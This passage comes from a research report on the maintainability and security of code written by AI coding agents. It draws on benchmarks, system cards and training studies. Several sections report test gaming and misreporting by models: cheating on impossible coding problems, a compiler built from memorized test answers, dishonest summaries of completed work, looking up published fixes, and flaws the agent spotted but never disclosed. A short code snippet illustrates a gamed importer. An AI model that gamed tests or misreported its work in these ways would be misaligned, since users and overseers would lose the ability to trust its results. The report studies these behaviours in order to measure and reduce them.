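The gap is large, but the comparison has weaknesses beyond the difference in specifications. The researchers also report that the agents' erosion grew five times as fast per step. But a step in the benchmark adds a whole set of features, while a step in a repository's history is the interval between two sampled commits (saved changes), which could cover a small edit or months of work. Verbosity also rose over time in 68% of the human repositories with enough history, not far below the agents' 75.5%. A high verbosity score can also reflect a deliberate choice, as in the widely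 used library `transformers`, which scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate copy of similar code for each family of models.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI has published results for several models released since GPT-5.5. The table shows a selection, with the human repositories for reference:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
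| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human repositories | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, but it leads GPT-5.5 by only three stages out of 196. Core rates have risen by a few points. The clearest change is that the newer models write less padding, and GPT-6 Astra scores slightly better on verbosity than the average human repository. Erosion, the concentration of decisions in large functions, has not improved in the same way, and all of the newer models in the table remain well above the human average.

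More reasoning effort seems to improve design but not correctness. Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded and less verbose code at the extra-high setting than at medium, but it cost about four times as much and strictly solved three fewer stages. Asking for clean code also reduces erosion and verbosity, though the code usually still gets worse from stage to stage. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini model.

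Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one stage predicted trouble at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.018), and its correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.167. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion therefore describes something many programmers dislike, but it is a poor predictor of whether an agent will fail. Changing the CC limit or the weight given to length did not alter this conclusion.

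Different measures of design also give conflicting results. GPT-5.5 lost more than two-thirds of its successes when Ehrenberg's benchmark took taste into account, but its erosion on SlopCodeBench is among the lowest for agents working without quality instructions.

### The same task on human code and on agent code

In SlopCodeBench, later stages could be harder simply because the program is bigger. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with CodeThread, a method that gives agents the same task on two versions of a program.

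The experiment starts with an existing benchmark task, which consists of a real repository, a requested change and the tests for that change. The researchers delete the code inside the functions that the task concerns, and an agent rewrites them from a description. This gives two versions of the program, one with the developers' original functions and one with the agent's. The same model then makes the requested change to each version, and the benchmark's tests determine whether it succeeded.

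The rewritten functions had to pass all the existing tests, so the agent's version was not visibly broken. They also had to fail the tests for the requested change, which showed that the change was still needed. The second condition may slightly disadvantage the agents, because it excludes cases where the rewritten code no longer contained the bug.

Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and compared the four models on the tasks where every model had produced a usable rewrite. The table shows the change in each model's success rate, in percentage points, when it built on its own code instead of human code. The task counts in the first three rows are derived from the published percentages.

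| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates were lower on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. In the largest drop, 13.1 points, GLM-4.7 completed 117 tasks on human code and 83 on its own. The bottom two rows are weak evidence because every difference on SWE-Bench Multilingual is a single task, as is Claude's gain on FeatBench. GPT-5 is a more serious exception because it did about equally well on human and agent code in the two larger benchmarks. Patel and colleagues suggest that its lower success rate on human code left less room for a drop.

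Averaged across the models, the loss was about eight points on refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), six on new features and four on bug fixes. Across all results, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, with the model succeeding only on the human version in 292 and only on the agent version in 162. Chance alone would seldom produce such an uneven split, although the cases are not fully independent because the same tasks recur across models. The 162 cases also show how much luck affects the results, since each model had only one attempt per version.

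All four models are now old, so it is unclear whether current models still show the penalty measured with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, or how large it would be.

### Why the agent's version caused more failures

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiment, reports that complexity and verbosity also rose more when agents built on agent code. The later analysis does not support the conclusion that the complexity caused the failures.

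Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which version led to success in the cases where only one did. Standard measures of complexity, including CC, had no detectable effect. But if the agent's rewrite changed how the program validates input or handles errors, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The odds also rose when the model added more code to the agent version than to the human one while making the requested change.

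A rewritten function may accept different inputs from the original, replace a missing value with a default and carry on, or respond differently when an operation fails. In one C program, the original function stopped and reported failure if it could not move a piece of data. The agent's version printed the error message and continued if the message contained certain words. In a web application, the agent disabled a menu option that had been clickable. When it later added a second option, it copied the mistake, and all nine tests for the new feature failed because the expected dialog box never opened.

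None of these changes would stand out as bad design. The code may be short and readable, and it passed the existing tests, but it behaves differently in situations those tests don't cover.

The finding relies on a language model's classifications of the changes, although a human auditor confirmed 48 of 50 sampled classifications and a second model's classifications gave a similar result. The predictors together also explain only a small part of the variation. The researchers traced individual failures and could attribute 20.6% of them to a difference between the agent's rewrite and the original. Another 74.4% had some other cause, which the researchers did not identify.

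The comparison also favours the human version for reasons that have little to do with maintainability. The repositories are public, so a model may remember the official fix, which fits the original functions better than rewritten ones. Developers also wrote the request and its tests with the original code in mind. If the original rejects a certain input and a test expects that rejection, an agent version that accepts the input fails that test, even if accepting it would have been reasonable. However, other parts of a real program do depend on such unwritten behaviour, and changing it by accident is a maintenance problem.

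### When developers work with an assistant

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, provides the best evidence that AI-assisted code is no harder to maintain. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without one. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other participants one of these solutions to extend without AI.

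The two groups in the second phase did about equally well:

| Measure | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

CodeHealth is a maintainability score from CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis tools and employs the study's lead author. None of the differences is statistically significant. The code differed in some details. People who extended AI-assisted code made an overly complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, but they also removed such functions more often.

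The experiment could have missed a real difference. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 participants in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Their margin of error for the time difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, which rules out a very large slowdown but not a moderate one.

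The study's result also doesn't apply directly to agents that work alone. The study took place in late 2024, and most participants in the AI group used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor. The developers decided what to request, read the suggestions and rejected some of them, and nobody handed over the whole task. One participant with 30 years of experience compared the assistant to a knowledgeable but lazy colleague and had to keep asking for better solutions. Another let an assistant do most of the work while steering it like a new colleague, and that solution received the highest CodeHealth score. It was also 3,094 lines long, compared with a median of 123 for the AI group. CodeHealth averages quality over all the lines in a program, so a lot of clean code can raise the score even if much of it is unnecessary.

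The results of the experiment and CodeThread can both be right. A developer who notices a strange default value can correct it before anyone builds on it, whereas CodeThread kept whatever the agent wrote as long as the existing tests passed. Also, people did the later work in one study and agents did it in the other.

### A close look at one feature

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes what an experienced developer catches in code written by agents. Doernenburg, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, maintains CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether automated software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, and he asked agents to add support for the rival service GitLab, first using the coding tool Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

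One of the problems concerned the access token, a kind of password that users need only for private projects. In Swift, CCMenu's programming language, text that may be absent has the type `String?`. The agent instead declared the token as `String`, which must always have a value, in all the functions that prepare requests to GitLab. The code compiled until another part of the program tried to make a request without a token.

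Doernenburg pasted the error message into Windsurf. The agent changed the function call to pass `apiToken ?? ""`, which substitutes an empty string for a missing token. This worked, but the program now represented "no token" in two ways, and every other call would have needed the same change. The right fix was to add a question mark to the parameter's type in the function declaration, which lets the function accept a missing token.

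He found other problems of this kind. An agent proposed a cache, a store of saved results, that served no purpose. It wrote complicated logic for a situation that arises on GitHub but not on GitLab. It also built web addresses from scratch in several places instead of calling the existing functions, and often left out those functions' option for redirecting the program to a test server.

The new feature worked in all these cases. The formulas from SlopCodeBench would probably detect the repeated address-building, but not the empty token, which adds almost nothing to the code's length or complexity. The empty token is much like the silent default values in CodeThread, where a program continues with a substitute instead of treating the value as missing. Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote, and he found the code from Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 better, though still not of high quality.

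### If agents also do the maintenance

One could object that tidy code is meant to help people, who read slowly and forget what they read. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and rewrite it on request. If agents do all the later work, design may no longer matter as long as the program passes its tests.

Some of the evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. In CodeThread, CC did not predict which version of a program would cause an agent to fail, and in SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted failure. Rules such as "keep functions short" may therefore matter less for agents than for people.

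Poor code hinders agents even when no person reads it. The maintainers in CodeThread were all agents, and three of the four models did worse on agent code in both of the larger benchmarks. Unnecessary code probably hinders them as well, since the next stage in SlopCodeBench tended to cost more when the program was longer, although bigger specifications may explain part of that.

An owner could also throw the code away and have an agent write it again. The first step of CodeThread does this on a small scale, with agents that received detailed descriptions covering expected errors and unusual inputs. Even so, the model that compared the results with the originals found more than cosmetic differences in 2,153 of 2,517 cases. Some affected only the method of calculation, but others changed what the program did. A rewrite can therefore remove a tangled function but also change behaviour that other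 code depends on without anyone noticing. An owner who relies on agents for maintenance may gain more from tests of bad input and failed operations than from a limit on function length.

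## Why code that passes its tests can still be incomplete

Code can pass every test and still be incomplete for two reasons. One is omission, where the agent never considers an unstated requirement. The other is test gaming, where the agent writes code that passes the tests without doing what they are meant to check.

The unchecked file names in the first section's ZIP importer are an omission. A gamed importer might look like this, if the project's test uploads a file called `sample.zip` and then searches for the word "budget":

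```python
def import_archive(archive_path, root):
    if os.path.basename(archive_path) == "sample.zip":
        search_index.add("notes.txt", "Budget", "Budget for 2026")
```

Both versions pass, but this one imports nothing.

### Signs of gaming in a code change

The gamed importer contains constants copied from the tests and a special case for one of the test inputs. Another sign of gaming is a weakened assertion in the test files. An assertion is the line of a test that checks the result. For example, an agent might change `assert search("budget") == ["notes.txt"]` to `assert search("budget") is not None`, which passes even if the search returns an empty list.

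None of these signs proves gaming, because a specification may call for a particular constant, and a test has to change when the required behaviour changes. A constant or new assertion is more suspicious when the task gives no reason for it and it only helps the tests pass.

### Measuring the gap with hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can overstate what a program does. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a program from a written specification. The smallest program is a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version), and the largest is the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

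The agent can read and run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the hidden tests, which combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, so the hidden tests add no requirements. The researchers' own program passes both sets.

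The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A small gap is not a mark of quality, since a program that fails everything has a gap of zero.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps, but even the strongest models had one. The gap also grew with the size of the task. It never exceeded 21 points when the researchers' version of the program had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points for some programs of more than 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points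 for every tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The newest models in the study have since had several successors.

Individual programs show what a gap can consist of:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made of memorized answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
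| SQL database with disconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In the first case, the Codex agent worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognized the test programs and returned the stored answers. The same run had earlier produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler, but the search program that managed the attempts selected the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

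The database's failure is less obvious. The agent built what the tests checked and left the rest unfinished. It wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns were available, so grouping failed on any column that came from a joined table. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that this was not cheating, but the specification did say that the features had to work together.

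When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that most failures came from features that did not work together or from unusual cases that the agent had not handled. Deliberate exploits were rare. The gap is therefore a good measure of incompleteness but not of cheating, even though the researchers call all of it "reward hacking", the usual research term for gaming a measure of success.

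The last program in the table is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with people supervising throughout. It passed a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, which check that valid programs run correctly. Nearly all its failures on the hidden tests were omissions, in which the compiler did not reject invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The supervision did not prevent this, because the tests guiding the work contained no invalid programs.

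Better visible tests help in some cases. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on closely connected code. It barely changed on several other tasks. More tests can show an agent what it has missed, but they don't help much if the agent cannot write it.

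### How often models game tests

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe how new models behaved in testing. Some of Anthropic's tests use coding problems with no legitimate solution, so a model must either cheat or admit failure. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of such problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

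These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, since most tasks do have a solution, but the effect of the instruction is more informative. The instruction nearly halved the newer model's rate but reduced the older model's by only a sixth, so the newer model was much better at holding back when asked to.

A user without programming knowledge may read only the agent's closing message, so it matters whether that message describes the work honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card as reporting dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even an honest summary, however, can leave out a flaw that the agent never noticed.

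OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, in which a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment discussion: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning also applies to Anthropic's figures, because each describes a particular set of tests.

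A model can also raise its score by finding an existing answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max looked up the published fix in 63% of its successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The score then overstates the model's ability, but the copied code may still be complete.

### What secure runs have in common

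Unlike test gaming, an omission leaves no trace in the code, so researchers have to study what the agent did while it worked. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks from the SusVibes benchmark, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a much smaller model, in the same agent program.

For each run, the researchers recorded whether the agent planned for a security risk, wrote a protection against it and tested that protection. They also noted whether the benchmark's security tests checked for that risk. On tasks where both models wrote working code, Qwen planned and tested for the relevant risk less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

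The two models differ in many other ways, so Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions with its insecure ones. Among 166 working solutions, writing the relevant protection correlated most strongly with passing the security tests (0.469), followed by planning it (0.285) and testing it (0.199). But agents that wrote or ran security tests of any kind, relevant or not, were slightly less likely to produce secure code (a correlation of −0.194).

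An agent can therefore put a lot of effort into security and still miss the flaw that matters. On the ZIP task, it might limit the size of uploads and test that limit carefully, but never check the file names. Agents may test more on tasks that are harder to secure, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that testing does harm.

The strongest of these correlations is the least surprising, since code with the right protection will usually resist the attack. Planning is better evidence about omission because it comes before the code, but its correlation is modest. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the runs, including its own. When it judged whether a risk was the relevant one, it could not see which model wrote the code or whether the code passed.

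### Flaws that agents recognize afterwards

Sun and colleagues tested whether agents recognize the flaws they introduce, using tasks in real C and C++ projects that already contained similar vulnerable code. After an agent wrote a vulnerable function, they asked it to review the function for bugs. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked why it had written the code that way.

| Model | Identified its own flaw when asked | Said it had followed similarly vulnerable code | Warned of the flaw in its closing message |
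|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents recognized the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A review counted as recognition only if it named the specific flaw. The agents attributed their choice to existing code in 76.5% of cases. So in most cases, the agent could spot the mistake but had neither avoided it nor mentioned it to the user.

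The question about bugs may have helped the agents, since it hints that there is something to find. Sun and colleagues also asked it only of agents whose code was vulnerable, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 69.9%. An agent that reports several suspected bugs in any code it reviews would score well on this test, but its false alarms would make it tiresome to use.

The agents' explanations need similar caution, because a model asked why it wrote something gives a plausible reason that may not be the real cause. In this case, other evidence supports the reason given. The agents wrote secure code more often when the researchers made the similar code in the project secure.

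### Whether a model's confidence is a useful warning

Asking the model how likely its code is to be secure can give a user an earlier warning only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure are secure.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with three models and 36,000 short Python programs. After writing each program, the model estimated the probability that it was secure. The researchers then ran functional tests and attacks. They sorted the programs into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

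ECE = Σ (share of programs in the group) × |average confidence − share actually secure|

Suppose a model gives half its programs a 0.9 probability of being secure and the other half 0.6, but only 40% of the first half and 30% of the second are secure. Its expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.40.

| Model | All short programs | Short programs that work | Repository changes that build |
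|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Almost all of the errors were overestimates of how secure the code was. This is partly because the researchers told the models to assume that their code worked when estimating its security, but then counted every program that failed its functional tests as insecure. The second column excludes those programs, which reduces the error by about a third and leaves only the error due to real overconfidence.

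The last column comes from 125 tasks in which the model had to repair a known vulnerability in a larger project. Even among changes that built successfully, the model's average confidence was far too high. Of all changes, between 70% and 83% failed despite the model rating them at least 80% likely to be secure. The equivalent figure for the short programs is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For GPT-4o-mini, one gives 33.9% and another 16.9%.

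All three models are much weaker than today's leading agents, so the exact numbers are now of limited use. A high confidence rating still needs supporting evidence before anyone relies on it. Asking for specific bugs, as Sun and colleagues did, gives the user something to check, unlike a percentage.

### Whether agents make features work "at all costs"

Some failures happen because a coding agent knowingly gives up another requirement to make a feature work, which is what people literally describe when they say that agents make features work "at all costs". The evidence suggests that most failures have other causes.

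The compiler made of memorized answers is the clearest example of an agent sacrificing a requirement. An agent that looks up the right answers and stores them can hardly believe that it is writing a compiler. The search program is also partly responsible, because it discarded the genuine compiler. The impossible coding problems are another example, because a model that cheats less when told not to cheat could have cheated less without being told. Kimi-K3 similarly sacrificed a requirement when it dismissed its own failing security test as too strict.

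Security can also conflict with compatibility. Siddiq and colleagues asked models to repair programs that used a dangerous function without changing the programs' behaviour. The models never succeeded when the repair required replacing that function. They usually kept it and added superficial checks. When the researchers explicitly allowed changes that break compatibility, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of the vulnerabilities and Gemini 2.0 Flash removed 42%. This suggests that the models had been putting compatibility ahead of security, though the new instruction may also have helped by naming dangerous functions and giving an example of a safe replacement. Many of the repaired programs stopped working.

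The evidence that agents never considered a requirement is broader. Kimi-K3 never tried a malicious file on its YAML importer. Qwen 3.5 35B seldom planned for the relevant risk in the SusVibes tasks. The agents that recognized their flaws on review had mostly said nothing about them before. This last result is harder to interpret, because an agent that said nothing might still have noticed the flaw and decided to match the existing code.

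Missing knowledge is the hardest explanation to establish. The agents studied by Sun and colleagues failed to find the flaw in about 30% of cases, even when asked to look for bugs. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize it, or they may have reviewed the code carelessly. Wang and colleagues gave a model increasingly detailed hints. Naming the type of weakness barely improved security, while describing specific malicious inputs and the correct response helped much more. They conclude that the model had learned about the type of weakness but could not use that knowledge to identify a concrete threat to the code it was writing. However, the most detailed hints nearly give away the solution, so their success doesn't show which part of the knowledge was missing.

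The phrase "at all costs" therefore describes a minority of the documented cases. More often, the agent applied too little of its knowledge or stopped when the visible tests passed.

### How rewards based on tests could produce these failures

The training described in the first section offers an explanation for omissions. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares their rewards. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

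advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Wang and colleagues used this method with rewards for security as well as function. A working and secure solution earns 1, a working but insecure one 0.5, and one that doesn't work −0.5. The table compares their rewards with a simpler scheme that pays 1 for passing the functional tests and 0 for failing, in an invented group of four attempts:

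| Attempt | Advantage with functional tests only | Advantage with security tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| Works but is insecure | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Works but is insecure | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Does not work | −1.73 | −1.61 |

Training that uses only functional tests reinforces secure and insecure solutions equally. This group has twice as many insecure solutions, so insecure coding gets twice as much reinforcement overall, even without any deliberate neglect of security.

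The same process may explain what commercial agents omit, but this is an inference. Companies train their models with many other signals, and the models also learn from public code that contains the same vulnerabilities, which could explain the omissions instead. The two causes could easily reinforce each other if models learn insecure patterns from public code and the tests fail to correct them.

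Faulty tests may make matters worse. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes training tasks whose tests check something unrelated to the request or require a spelling mistake in the output. A model that follows the request carefully fails such a task, while one that guesses what the tests check for may pass. A model trained on enough of these tasks could plausibly learn to give the tests more weight than the request.

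The evidence that training can cause test gaming is more direct. Hubinger and co-authors (2025) at Anthropic and Redwood Research trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and it learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. They had first taught the model about such exploits, so the experiment shows that the rewards can reinforce gaming, but not how often a model would discover it on its own.

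The Qwen Team also counted shortcuts in one of its models' training attempts. The model fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, but these succeeded less often than average (51.6% compared with 60.0%). Attempts in which it found an existing solution succeeded more often (72.3%). Rewards therefore seem to encourage looking up answers more than overfitting to the tests. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may start fitting its code to the tests only after an honest approach has failed.

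When the Qwen Team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the model's behaviour during training, the share of benchmark tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is the best evidence here that cheating depends on how developers design the rewards, and that they can reduce it without making a model less capable.

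Gaming can increase even without further training. In an earlier experiment on making code run faster, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues let agents make repeated changes, kept the versions that scored best on a simple speed test, and then measured the code in realistic use. Between the 10th and the 100th step, the gap between success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points. The models did not change, so selecting the best-scoring versions was enough to favour code that did well only on the simple test.

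Missing knowledge is a different problem for training by rewards, which can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. The model that Wang and colleagues trained never produced a successful attempt for one type of weakness, unsafe file uploads, during reinforcement learning, so there was no secure solution for the rewards to reinforce.

### Training that targets omissions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether different training would make an agent leave out less. They first trained versions of Qwen 3.5 35B to imitate a stronger model's successful work. One version was trained only on secure solutions, and another on a mixture of ordinary and security-focused programming. A third was trained on a "security suite", which added exercises in identifying likely weaknesses before coding and in writing tests that distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. They then trained this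 third version further, using either the rewards described above or hints about the specific vulnerability.

The table gives the share of tasks on which the code both worked and was secure:

| Training | New web applications | Features in existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Secure solutions only | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| Mixture of programming tasks | 24.1% | 10.0% |
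| Security suite | 32.2% | 12.7% |
| Security suite, then rewards | 33.9% | 14.0% |
| Security suite, then hints | 32.9% | 15.3% |

On new applications, training on the suite worked better than training on a mixture of almost the same size, so practice in planning and testing seems to help in ways that examples of secure code do not. Some of the improvement came from writing more code that worked, but the share of working code that was secure also rose, from 55% before training to 68% with the suite, compared with 58% with secure solutions alone.

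The results were much weaker on existing projects. Learning from secure solutions alone made the model's code work slightly more often, but less of it was both functional and secure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model copied how the solutions implemented the feature without learning why they were secure. The best version gained two percentage points.

The model also improved on types of weakness that were absent from its training. Before training, it wrote working code for 16 of 78 such tasks from SusVibes, and the code was also secure for 6 of them. The version trained with hints wrote working code for 30 tasks, and the code was also secure for 15, so half of its working code was still vulnerable.

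## How the wording of the task changes the result

Adding a sentence that asks for security can nearly double the share of tasks on which a current agent writes working, secure code, but more than half of the tasks still end without a secure solution. Listing concrete requirements and asking for clean code also help, but they can add libraries, cost or errors. The evidence that pressure makes code worse is weak and comes from older models.

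### One sentence that asks for security

Wu and colleagues gave four of their six agents all 450 tasks again, with one sentence added to each. In that sentence, they asked for code that works "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", without naming a specific security risk. They left the specifications unchanged.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
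|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

For three models, the functional-and-secure rate rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, and their code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, or five tasks, which could easily be chance because each model had one attempt per task. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test with the highest- and lowest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3.

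For many tasks, the gains suggest that models already had the knowledge to write secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol secured 97 more tasks when given a sentence with no information about how to secure anything, so it must already have been able to write the right defence in most of those cases and left it out. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack secure-coding knowledge, an explanation that fits DeepSeek-V4-Pro better. The experts who read its failed runs from the main test found larger gaps in basic defences than in any other model's runs, including validation that existed in name only.

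The reminder helped with some kinds of flaw much more than others. For the three models that responded to it, the functional-and-secure rate reached about 50% in deserialization, path handling and memory safety. Many of these flaws have a standard fix near the line that causes them, such as a YAML parser's safe mode. The rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. An agent often cannot work out from the code which data are confidential or which addresses a server may contact, and a general reminder does not include this information.

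### Why hints did less in SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their standard prompt for the SusVibes tasks already included a general security reminder, and they tested two stronger versions with one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, in SWE-agent. In the first, the agent read descriptions of every weakness type in the benchmark, picked those that seemed relevant, and wrote the code with them in mind. In the second, the researchers named the weakness type that the task was meant to test and asked the agent to avoid it.

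| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Even when the prompt named the exact type of flaw to avoid, the agent wrote secure solutions to only six more of the 186 tasks. When it chose the flaw types itself, it wrote five more secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones. On some tasks it had previously solved securely, its new solutions failed the functional tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and neglected ordinary requirements and unusual cases.

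The agent was also poor at predicting which types of security weakness a task involved. It picked an average of 7.2 types per task, although a typical task had only one. Even on the tasks it went on to secure, it missed a third of the correct types.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder. Zhao and colleagues compared a reminder with more elaborate advice, so their experiment doesn't show how much effect the reminder itself had.

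The choice of model probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the same sentence on the same tasks raised one model's score by 21.5 points and another's by 1.1. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025 and may have been less able to act on such advice than the best models of 2026.

The wording matters too. "Avoid path traversal" names a category of weakness, but the agent still has to find the line of code that an attacker could exploit. The hints that Wang and colleagues tested also helped much more when they gave more detail than the category. Differences between the tasks are a less likely explanation, since both benchmarks use real projects and hidden tests. But SusVibes covers more types of weakness, and reminders help with only some of them. Running a current model on SusVibes with and without the general reminder would distinguish between these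 explanations.

### A list of concrete requirements

A user can also list the protections the program must have. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested this with descriptions of 100 web applications, from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from a plain prompt and once from one with security requirements, for a total of 400 applications.

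The two prompts for each application differed by one paragraph. For the simplest application, the plain prompt asked for a web page with a name field and a button that displays a greeting. It also asked for a list of the libraries used and a short guide to running the program. The other prompt added a paragraph based on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. Among other things, this paragraph required safe database queries, hashed passwords (stored in a scrambled form), access control, secure cookies and error messages that reveal no internal details. Its wording was the same for every application, so the prompt for the greeting page also required hashed passwords, although the page has no user accounts.

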